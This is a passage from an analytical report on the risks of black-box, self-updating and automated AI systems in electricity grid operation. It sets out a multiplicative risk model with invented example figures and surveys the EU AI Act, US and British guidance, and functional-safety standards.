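F is the number of faults that arise in a year. D is the chance that engineers detect a fault before the model is used, and R is the chance that a reviewer or a safeguard stops the action in time. A black box mainly lowers D, dynamic updates mainly raise F, and automation mainly lowers R.

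The numbers in this table are invented to show how the properties combine.

| Properties present | F | D | R | Harmful actions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Black box | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Dynamic updates | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Automation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Black box and updates | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Black box and automation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
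| Updates and automation | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 |
| All three | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |

Each property alone raises the rate of harmful actions from one every 100 years to one every 20 or 25 years, but all three together raise it to one a year. Adding the three separate increases to the starting rate would give 0.12 a year, about an eighth of the combined rate.

How much a safeguard helps also depends on the system's other properties. Restoring review to a system that is automated but otherwise sound prevents 0.04 harmful actions a year. In a system with all three properties, the same review prevents 0.8, or 20 times as many. The scoring method gives the same credit in both cases for changing automation from "yes" to "no".

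Adding weights can rank systems correctly even when the factors multiply, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In this example, a black box and automation each multiply the rate by 5, and updates multiply it by 4. Adding weights proportional to the logarithms of these numbers, about 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60, would rank the eight combinations in exactly the right order. A weighted count can therefore give a reasonable order even though the distances between scores mean little, and Heymann and colleagues present their method as a way to identify the most critical systems, not to classify them definitively.

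The reply fails when a factor is zero. The Swiss savings estimate isn't connected to any equipment, so it directly triggers zero harmful grid actions, no matter how opaque it is or how often it changes. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which no ordinary weight can represent, so a scoring system still adds points for opacity and updates even though the tool can't act on the grid.

The reach of a failure should also multiply the result. Suppose that a wrong savings estimate costs €10,000 to correct, and that a wrong security label has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a blackout that costs €1 billion. If each error happens once a year, the expected annual costs are €10,000 and €1 million. These figures are also invented, but a hundredfold difference is plausible, even though the two cases tie in the equal-weight ranking.

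Heymann and colleagues come close to this logic when they discuss the EU AI Act. They suggest that its high-risk category for safety components roughly corresponds to systems with a "yes" for real-time data, automation and wide harm. Under such a rule, a single "no" excludes a system, just as a single zero makes a product zero. Only security assessment and autonomous switching meet all three conditions.

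Some frameworks start with the consequences. In the first phase of Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), organisations assess how serious the consequences of an AI use could be. Those that continue to the second phase choose engineering, operational and governance safeguards to match. This avoids spending much effort on an opaque tool that can't do much damage, but an organisation still needs something like F, D and R to choose between safeguards for systems that can do a lot of damage.

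The formula can also represent cases in which a property lowers the risk, whereas the scoring method always counts a "yes" against a system. A demand forecaster that nobody updates accumulates faults through drift, as the French models did during the lockdown, so updating may reduce F. Automation may prevent harm when people are too slow to act, but that benefit must be calculated separately because the formula counts only wrong actions, not failures to act.

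### How the properties make each other worse

Multiplying the three factors assumes that each property changes only its own factor. In practice, the properties interact.

Updates to a black box are harder to check because an engineer can't judge a change by looking at the weights and has to repeat the tests. Frequent updates also leave less time for those tests. Suppose monthly updates cut D from 0.9 to 0.7 for a readable model. The rate for updates alone then rises from 0.04 to 0.12 a year (2 × 0.3 × 0.2).

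A black box also weakens human review. An operator who can't see why a model recommends an action has to solve the problem independently, run a simulation or trust the model. If this cuts R from 0.8 to 0.5, the rate for a black box alone rises from 0.05 to 0.125. Suppose a model is both opaque and frequently updated, so that D falls to 0.3 and R to 0.5. The rate is then 2 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.7 a year, even though a person approves every action. That is 70 times the starting rate and more than three times the 0.2 in the table.

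Automating this model would only double the rate, from 0.7 to 1.4, because the operator's review was already catching few of the opaque model's errors. Automating a sound and readable model multiplies the rate by five. Requiring human approval is therefore a fairly weak remedy for an opaque, frequently changing model. A utility would do better to freeze the model between thorough tests, or to put firm limits on what its outputs can do.

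Updates and automation can form a loop in which a controller learns from the effects of its own mistakes. In the earlier example, ten inverters each absorb 0.5 megavars for every per cent of excess voltage, and each megavar lowers the voltage by 0.1%. The product of these three numbers is 0.5, which is below the limit of 1, so the voltage settles. If the controller learns the grid's response from measurements, and a faulty meter shows only 40% of the real change in voltage, it will estimate that each megavar lowers the voltage by 0.04%. To compensate, it will raise each inverter's response from 0.5 to 1.25 megavars. When a technician repairs the meter, the product becomes 10 × 1.25 × 0.1, or 1.25, and the voltage swings grow until the controller relearns the correct value or relays disconnect the inverters.

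This required both dynamic updating and automation. A fixed controller would have kept its original response, and an engineer who had to approve each change could have asked why the grid's response had apparently fallen by more than half overnight.

A self-adjusting controller contributed to a fatal accident long before modern AI. In November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its control system adjusted the strength of its own responses in flight, but it contained no neural network, and engineers could read its design. When the plane came out of a spin, the system began to oscillate, which prevented it from reducing its response as the plane descended into denser air. The plane pitched more and more violently until it broke apart.

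### When two safeguards miss the same faults

In the formula, R has to be the chance of stopping a fault that has already escaped detection, which is usually lower than the chance of stopping an ordinary fault.

Suppose that 90% of faults produce obviously strange outputs and 10% produce plausible ones. Testing catches 99% of the strange ones and 9% of the plausible ones, or 90% overall. Reviewers shown a random selection of faults would catch 85% of the strange ones and 35% of the plausible ones, or 80% overall. About 6% of faults get past both checks, rather than the 2% given by multiplying the two miss rates, 10% and 20%. Testing removes nearly all the strange faults, so 91% of the faults that reach reviewers are plausible, and reviewers catch only about 40% of the faults they see.

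The gap is widest when both safeguards share a source of error. If the developers tested a stability model with a simulator that leaves out an inverter's trip setting, an operator who checks the model's advice in the same simulator will get the same wrong answer. The operator's check then adds almost no protection against this kind of fault, even if it works well against others.

Chemical and fuel companies have long faced this problem. They use layers of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a triggering event by the chance that each protective layer fails. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England, and the vapour exploded. The official investigation then recommended that the industry assess its safety systems with commonly agreed methods, according to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, published by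 Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE. The reviewers found that companies treated dependencies inconsistently in their calculations and did not consider human factors adequately.

The regulator's research laboratory, the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), warns that the method requires every layer to be independent of the others and of the control system, and that significant dependence between failures violates this assumption. An independent layer must be able to detect a problem, decide what to do and act without relying on any other safeguard. The laboratory identifies operators as a particular difficulty because they both run the process and act as a safeguard against its failure.

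Few human reviews of AI recommendations would pass this test. If an operator learns about an overload from a model, reads the same model's proposed solution and checks it against the same forecast, the operator depends on the AI system for detection and much of the decision. A relay with its own sensor comes much closer to passing. A utility that wants to multiply its risk estimate by R should therefore separately count the protection that would remain if the model and all its data were wrong.

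### Getting usable numbers

One objection to the formula is that nobody knows F, D or R for a real grid model. A reliable estimate of D might take months, while a company can answer seven yes-or-no questions in an afternoon. A regulator with thousands of systems to compare can't ask for a full analysis of each.

The questions are useful for an initial inventory, especially if whoever answers them cites evidence. The utility can then set aside systems that can't affect equipment or important decisions, and estimate F, D and R for the rest, starting with a log of faults. Suppose that over two years it records 20 faults, of which testing caught 15, operators caught four of the remaining five, and one took effect. That gives an F of 10 a year, a D of 0.75 and an R of 0.8. The product is 10 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.5 harmful actions a year, which matches the one recorded in two years.

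Such a log leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet, and these are likely to be the plausible ones. Estimates based on it therefore tend to be too low for F and too high for D and R. Early tests can also miss many failures. In the first RTE competition, three agents completed all ten final test scenarios, which by itself can't rule out a failure rate of 25%. When Marot and colleagues ran two of these agents on a larger set of month-long scenarios, one failed five times and the other 11 times.

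The agent with five failures checked its proposed actions in a simulator before acting, and the one with 11 never did. This fits the idea that checking actions beforehand raises R, but the agents also differed in their training and in the actions they used. Another competitor's agent relied heavily on simulation and still failed nine times. To measure the check's effect, researchers would have to run the same agent with and without it.

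Where estimates are poor, a utility can use ranges. If F is between 0.5 and 2, the share of faults that testing misses is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the share that nobody stops is between 0.2 and 1, multiplying them gives between 0.01 and 1 harmful action a year. That range is too wide to support a decision to deploy the model, but the utility can use it to decide what to measure next. Testing and review each contribute a factor of five to the uncertainty, and review is often cheaper to measure, because instructors can insert wrong recommendations into training sessions. If operators stop between 60% and 80% of plausible errors, the top of the range falls from 1 to 0.4.

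## What laws, standards and regulators require

Most of the rules that bind grid operators in 2026 predate modern AI, and few AI-specific rules apply to them yet. The European Union's AI Act deals with black-box models, dynamic updates and automation, but its requirements for infrastructure don't apply until December 2027. The most specific advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment.

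| Rule or document | Binding? | Who it is for | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk requirements | Yes | Companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems in the EU | From 2 December 2027 |
| NERC's CIP-010 | Yes | Operators of the more important grid control systems in the US and parts of Canada | 2016, current form 2022 |
| British energy licence conditions | Yes | Licensed energy companies | Before AI |
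| Ofgem's AI guidance | No | Anyone using AI in Britain's energy sector | May 2025, revised May 2026 |
| Nine-agency joint guidance | No | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | December 2025 |
| IEC 61508 | Only if a law, regulator or contract requires it | Makers and users of electronic safety systems | 1998, second edition 2010 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Developers who use AI in or near safety systems | 2024 |

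### Which grid systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in electricity supply is high-risk if its provider, usually the developer, intends it to be a safety component. The Act defines a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers health, safety or property. A program that finds the cheapest dispatch may meet only the second part of this definition, because it has no safety function but its failure could black out a region.

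The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) concentrate on the first half. Under the draft, a safety component has to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly. Tools that only inform people or optimise performance don't count. The organisation using the system must also be one that its government has formally identified as a critical entity. The draft gives these examples for electricity:

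| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar or drone control guarding a site | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | None given beyond the description |
| Anomaly detection whose results an operator checks | No | Only enriches decision-making |
| Demand forecasting to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
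| Warnings of likely outages, sent to the control centre | No | One precaution among several, and doesn't act by itself |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to potential harm |

The two kinds of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart. A model that labels grid states as safe or unsafe, and gives those labels to an operator to consider, fits both descriptions. Classification depends on the provider's stated purpose, so a provider could probably get either classification by wording the documentation differently.

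The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also weak, because it points out that a false warning doesn't cause an outage, but a missing warning is more dangerous. In 2003, operators in Ohio didn't notice lines failing because their alarms had stopped working. In its draft, the Commission assumes that other safeguards exist, which makes a missed warning less serious. Even so, it treats a translation tool for transport control centres and drivers as a safety component, though that tool is no closer to the equipment than an outage warning.

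The emphasis on physical integrity is a larger problem, because a blackout can endanger people without damaging the grid. In Spain, relays disconnected power plants to protect them, and the whole peninsula lost power. Under a strict reading of the draft, an AI system that set off such a blackout might not be a safety component if its purpose was to reduce costs. *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*, from the Bavarian innovation agency Bayern Innovativ, gives more weight to the second half of the definition. It excludes systems that only optimise or automate, but includes those whose failure would endanger health and safety.

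Heymann and colleagues suggested that the high-risk category roughly matches systems with real-time data, automation and wide potential harm. The Commission's draft doesn't support this. The Commission writes that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose falls within a high-risk use, although one reason it gives for excluding the outage-warning tool is that the tool doesn't act by itself. Autonomous switching would probably be high-risk if its provider described it as preventing overloads that could damage lines, but it might not be if the provider described it as reducing the cost of congestion, even though the same wrong action would do the same damage.

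Providers can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts, because the Commission would assess AI systems that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one. Under the draft, providers are to consider whether another system could prevent the harm, so a good backup can count in their favour as long as it doesn't share the model's data or errors.

The critical-entity condition could leave out some automated systems that matter to the grid. For example, software that a company uses to control 100,000 car chargers is high-risk under the draft only if the company's government has identified it as a critical entity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, points out that the same AI system can therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. EU countries had until July 2026 to identify their critical entities.

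The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. In September, the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page still described the guidelines as a draft. The final version won't be law, but the authorities that enforce the Act will use it as their starting point, so a provider who disagrees with it will need to have documented good reasons.

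### The postponement and the exemption for older systems

The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. One reason was the lack of harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general requirements into technical ones. Providers that follow these standards are presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

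Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. McCann FitzGerald notes an exception for systems used by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. Governments own several European grid operators, and it is unclear whether a state-owned company counts as a public authority.

A utility that installs a stability model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the requirements, while one that installs the same model a month later must comply from the start. The exemption also discourages updates, because a significant change ends it.

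### Rules on black-box models

Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, what it can and can't do, and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous. If the system has features that help explain its output, the instructions must describe them.

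Article 13 doesn't prohibit black-box models. A provider could supply a deep neural network with test results and post-hoc explanations, and argue that these are enough for operators to interpret its output. If the provider knew that the training data contained few windy nights, it would have to warn the operator, but it can't disclose a weakness it hasn't found.

Article 43 lets providers of infrastructure AI carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. This assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements before it goes into service. The provider is therefore also the first to judge whether the system is transparent enough. Authorities can check the assessment later, but by then a control room may have used the model for months.

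CISA and its partners treat the lack of explainability as a practical problem because engineers who can't tell how a model reached a decision take longer to correct errors and restore service, and auditors have less to examine. The agencies recommend interpretable models where possible. They call it an open question whether explanation tools are good enough for operational technology, which is a fair reading of the evidence on post-hoc explanations. They also advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need, as a fixed rule would for many fast control tasks.

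Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) strengthens the British regulator's expectations on transparency and explainability, partly because companies increasingly use AI for customer service and pricing. The guidance describes good practice and does not change existing legal duties. Ofgem considers the current framework suitable for AI, and licence conditions, such as the duty to treat customers fairly, apply whether or not a company uses AI. No licence condition prohibits black-box models as such. Companies with unusual or high-impact uses of AI can discuss the rules with Ofgem through its "Reg Lab".

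Functional safety standards are stricter. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a boiler before it explodes. It sets four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only in emergencies, the permitted chance of failure when needed is:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Faultless trials to show it is below the upper limit |
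|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The last column is calculated with the rule of three and isn't part of the standard. Reaching these numbers is harder than it looks because the trials have to be independent and resemble real emergencies. The limits are much harder to test for a system that acts continuously. At level 2, such a system must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this would take three million hours, or about 342 years, without a dangerous failure.

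The standard therefore relies heavily on how engineers develop the software, and for each level it lists techniques as recommended or not recommended. Its 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against AI at level 1 and marks it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4, though a developer can justify an exception to the independent assessor. The entry covers only AI used for fault correction, meaning software that predicts or repairs faults in the system itself. It doesn't directly address a neural network that performs the safety function, but many of the standard's other requirements, such as tracing each requirement through the design to a test, are very hard to meet with learned weights.

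ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, does more to accommodate such networks. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle the first with existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods to cover the gaps in those standards, and no adequate set of methods is known for the third. A short decision tree might fall into the first class, since engineers can check every branch. A deep stability network would belong in the second at best. The report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a multi-part technical specification, is meant to turn the report's approach into requirements.

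### Rules on dynamic updates

Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in service to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also counter any feedback loops that remain. A demand forecaster could create such a loop if its forecast prompted consumers to cut their use and it then learned from the resulting meter readings, although the draft guidelines wouldn't class it as high-risk. Article 15 also requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate.

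Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that wasn't planned in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning, the article exempts changes that the provider specified in advance, included in the original assessment and described in the technical documentation.

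Suppose a provider wants to retrain a stability model every month. The documentation could fix the network's design, its inputs and the threshold for classifying a grid state as "safe", and allow only the weights to change. It could also require each new version to pass a test on 30,000 dangerous grid states, and require new simulations whenever the grid changes. Versions that stayed within this plan would arguably need no new assessment. For an online-learning forecaster, the plan could instead set a tested range for its multipliers.

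The Act permits dynamic updates without requiring a person to approve each one, provided that someone has assessed the limits on those updates beforehand. This is sensible for models whose limits engineers can test. It is less reassuring for a large neural network, because a limit on how much the weights can change is a poor guide to how much the outputs can change.

### When an updated model becomes a new system

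Unplanned updates are the harder cases. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients. After a disease outbreak changes who arrives, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and alters its explanations. The provider insists it is the same system because its purpose and accuracy haven't changed. Many clinicians think it is a different one and want a full reassessment.

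A grid operator would have the same dispute if a vendor retrained its stability model after a region had added thousands of batteries. The Act's wording could support either side. Under Article 3, a change is substantial if compliance "is affected". Recital 128, which helps courts interpret the Act but isn't binding, refers to changes that "may affect" compliance. Any retraining of a black-box model may affect its accuracy, and nobody knows whether it has until the tests are finished. Under the recital's wording, almost every unplanned retraining would therefore create a new system, while the article would let the provider test first and then decide whether the change was substantial.

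Ferrario proposes a stricter test. An updated system remains the same only if it has the same function, has to meet the same trustworthiness requirements, and meets them to the same degree. This would make the decision easier to audit. Taken literally, though, the test would class a model as a new system after an update that made it more accurate, unless the provider had planned for the update. Ferrario presents the test as a way to think about audits and hasn't tried it as a compliance procedure.

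The Act also lacks a test for whether two copies in use at the same time are the same system. This matters when one vendor supplies many utilities. If a model fails at one of them, Ferrario points out, the authorities have to decide whether they must also correct or withdraw the other copies. Copies that learn online begin to differ on the first day, so evidence from one gradually becomes less applicable to the rest.

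These questions also affect the exemption for older systems, because recital 177 treats a "significant" design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Retraining an exempt model could therefore end its exemption, whereas drift caused by changes in the grid would not. This gives operators a reason to avoid retraining even when a model's errors are growing. The Commission could reduce this incentive by stating that routine retraining is not a significant change if the model's design and purpose stay the same.

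### Advice on drift and the American rules on change

CISA and its partners advise operators to set safe operating limits, monitor for drift, and return to a non-AI system if performance falls below a threshold. They also recommend updating models regularly with new operational data and validating them, including by testing them in a simulated environment before deployment. This is better advice than freezing a model, but the agencies don't specify who should approve an update or how much testing is enough.

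The agencies are more specific about vendors. Contracts should require vendors to describe a product's AI features, disclose where the models run, and let the operator switch the features off. Vendors should tell their customers if they find signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The agencies also suggest asking whether the product can run without a constant connection to the vendor. Running it that way would also make silent updates harder. Ofgem asks companies for "robust change control" but leaves the technical arrangements to them.

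In North America, the binding rule on changes is CIP-010, one of NERC's cybersecurity standards. It applies to control systems whose failure would have a medium or high impact on the grid. For each system, the utility has to keep a baseline that records:

- the operating system or firmware, with its version
- commercial or open-source software installed on purpose, with its version
- custom software
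- network ports that other computers can reach
- security patches

The utility must authorise and document any change to the baseline, then update the record within 30 days. It must also check that the change hasn't weakened the required security controls. For high-impact systems, it must test the change before installing it, where technically feasible, and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

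The five items do not include a model's weights, its training data or the threshold that turns a score into a decision. If a vendor installs a new version of its software on the utility's computers, the version number changes and the utility has to authorise the update. If the vendor replaces only the weights file and treats it as data, the baseline may stay the same. A model on the vendor's computers can change without altering anything the utility has recorded. Ampyx Cyber suggests that utilities start by listing which AI tools they use, what data the tools can reach and how their output affects the work.

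NERC's standards provide some protection against the worst case because they cover devices whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A hosted model that directly controlled transmission equipment would probably meet this definition, so the utility would have to bring the vendor's computers under the rules or not use the model. The standards probably would not cover a hosted tool that only advises planners.

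Even when an update does appear in the baseline, CIP-010's tests are meant to show that passwords, access limits and other security controls still work. A new version that mislabels windy nights could pass all of them. CIP-010 doesn't require tests of whether the model still gives correct answers, so a utility that wants to know has to add its own.

IEC 61508 marks "dynamic reconfiguration" as not recommended at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. The term means that software rearranges itself after a hardware fault, for example by moving its tasks to the processors that still work. The rule does not ban updates, and online learning is a different process from reconfiguration. But the same reason for caution applies to both processes, because in each case the running system is no longer quite the one that engineers assessed.

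### Rules on automation

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The Act also explicitly requires that the system enable them to stay aware of automation bias. A company that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

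Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to suit the risks, the context and the system's degree of autonomy, so a provider can argue that a voltage controller acting within a tenth of a second needs only a monitoring screen, a stop function and a safe fallback. This is the only workable reading for fast control. For slower systems, the weakness is that awareness of automation bias does little to prevent it. Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible, but it doesn't set the test Ben Green wanted, in which an institution shows that its reviewers catch errors.

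Article 73 requires a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to be reported within two days, compared with 15 days for most other serious incidents.

The nine agencies are more cautious about automation. They advise operators to "limit active control" of operational technology by AI that has no human in the loop, citing safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. They warn that problems can escalate before an operator notices. If an AI system does change the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, independent sensors and points at which a person can step in. Their guidance is not binding, and neither is NERC's white paper, which likewise gives operators the final say.

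The agencies' strongest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. This advice is still sound, although it is a year old and language models have improved considerably since. A lower error rate doesn't show that the remaining errors are harmless, and an operator can't test every situation a model might have to interpret. The advice doesn't rule out using a language model to suggest plans for a conventional simulator to check.

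To limit dependency on AI, the agencies recommend training staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. They don't suggest how often staff should practise or how to measure whether the training works.

On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). An audit doesn't create a new rule, but this one could show which AI tools utilities have and what those tools are allowed to do, information that regulators elsewhere mostly lack. If the auditors asked for a log of faults and rejected recommendations, they could also begin to estimate how well testing and review work.

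For engineers, ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers a more useful distinction than "with or without a human". It divides AI into five categories: AI that makes decisions within a safety function, AI that works there without making decisions, AI that helps engineers develop a safety system, AI outside the safety function that could still affect it indirectly, and AI separated well enough that it can't affect safety at all. Independent limits on its commands might move a solar farm's network from the first category to one of the last two. The limits, rather than the network, would then have to meet the strict requirements.

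### What compliance costs

In a consultation response, Eurelectric (2025), the association of Europe's electricity industry, asked the Commission to limit the Act's high-risk category to systems that directly affect safety and to leave out supporting algorithms. It argued that a broad definition would add work without improving safety. It also warned that the documentation and logging requirements could make projects unprofitable, delay new models and force companies to shut down useful algorithms because they lack the staff to comply.

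The Commission's draft grants much of the first request. Demand forecasting, one of the most common uses of AI on the grid, would fall outside the high-risk category, as would outage warnings and tools used solely for cybersecurity. For grid operators, the draft may exclude too much, including systems that could cause a blackout.

Eurelectric also asked whether a company that uses its own high-risk system is both provider and deployer (the Act's term for a user) and must therefore assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Under the Act, a utility that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is both, but Article 27 exempts critical-infrastructure systems from this assessment. Eurelectric's question about what "substantial modification" means remains open.

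*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the complaint about paperwork. The researchers split the Act's high-risk requirements into 87 obligations, and four specialists classified each one. Only a minority directly addressed risks specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most concerned documents or the organisation of the work. Most of the researchers work for Siemens, which sells grid equipment and has an interest in the result, but they published their rules for extracting the obligations, so others can repeat the exercise.

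Counting obligations doesn't measure their value, though. A log of inputs and outputs is paperwork in this sense, but engineers need it to investigate a failure, and missing recordings hampered the investigators at Odessa. Providing a contact address costs much less but does almost nothing to prevent failures.

Cost estimates are rough. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems, so a utility with five such systems would pay about €119,000 to €202,000. A company without a quality management system would also have to set one up, which Renda and colleagues (2021), in a study for the Commission's original proposal, estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

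These sums are small for a national transmission operator, but for a town's electricity company they could exceed what a modest AI tool would save, so Eurelectric's warning about useful algorithms is plausible there. Such a company could use a simpler method or buy a system whose provider spreads the cost over many customers. Buying a shared system saves money, but more utilities then depend on the same model and receive the same updates. Ignoring the requirements could cost far more than complying, since the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties, with lower limits for small companies.
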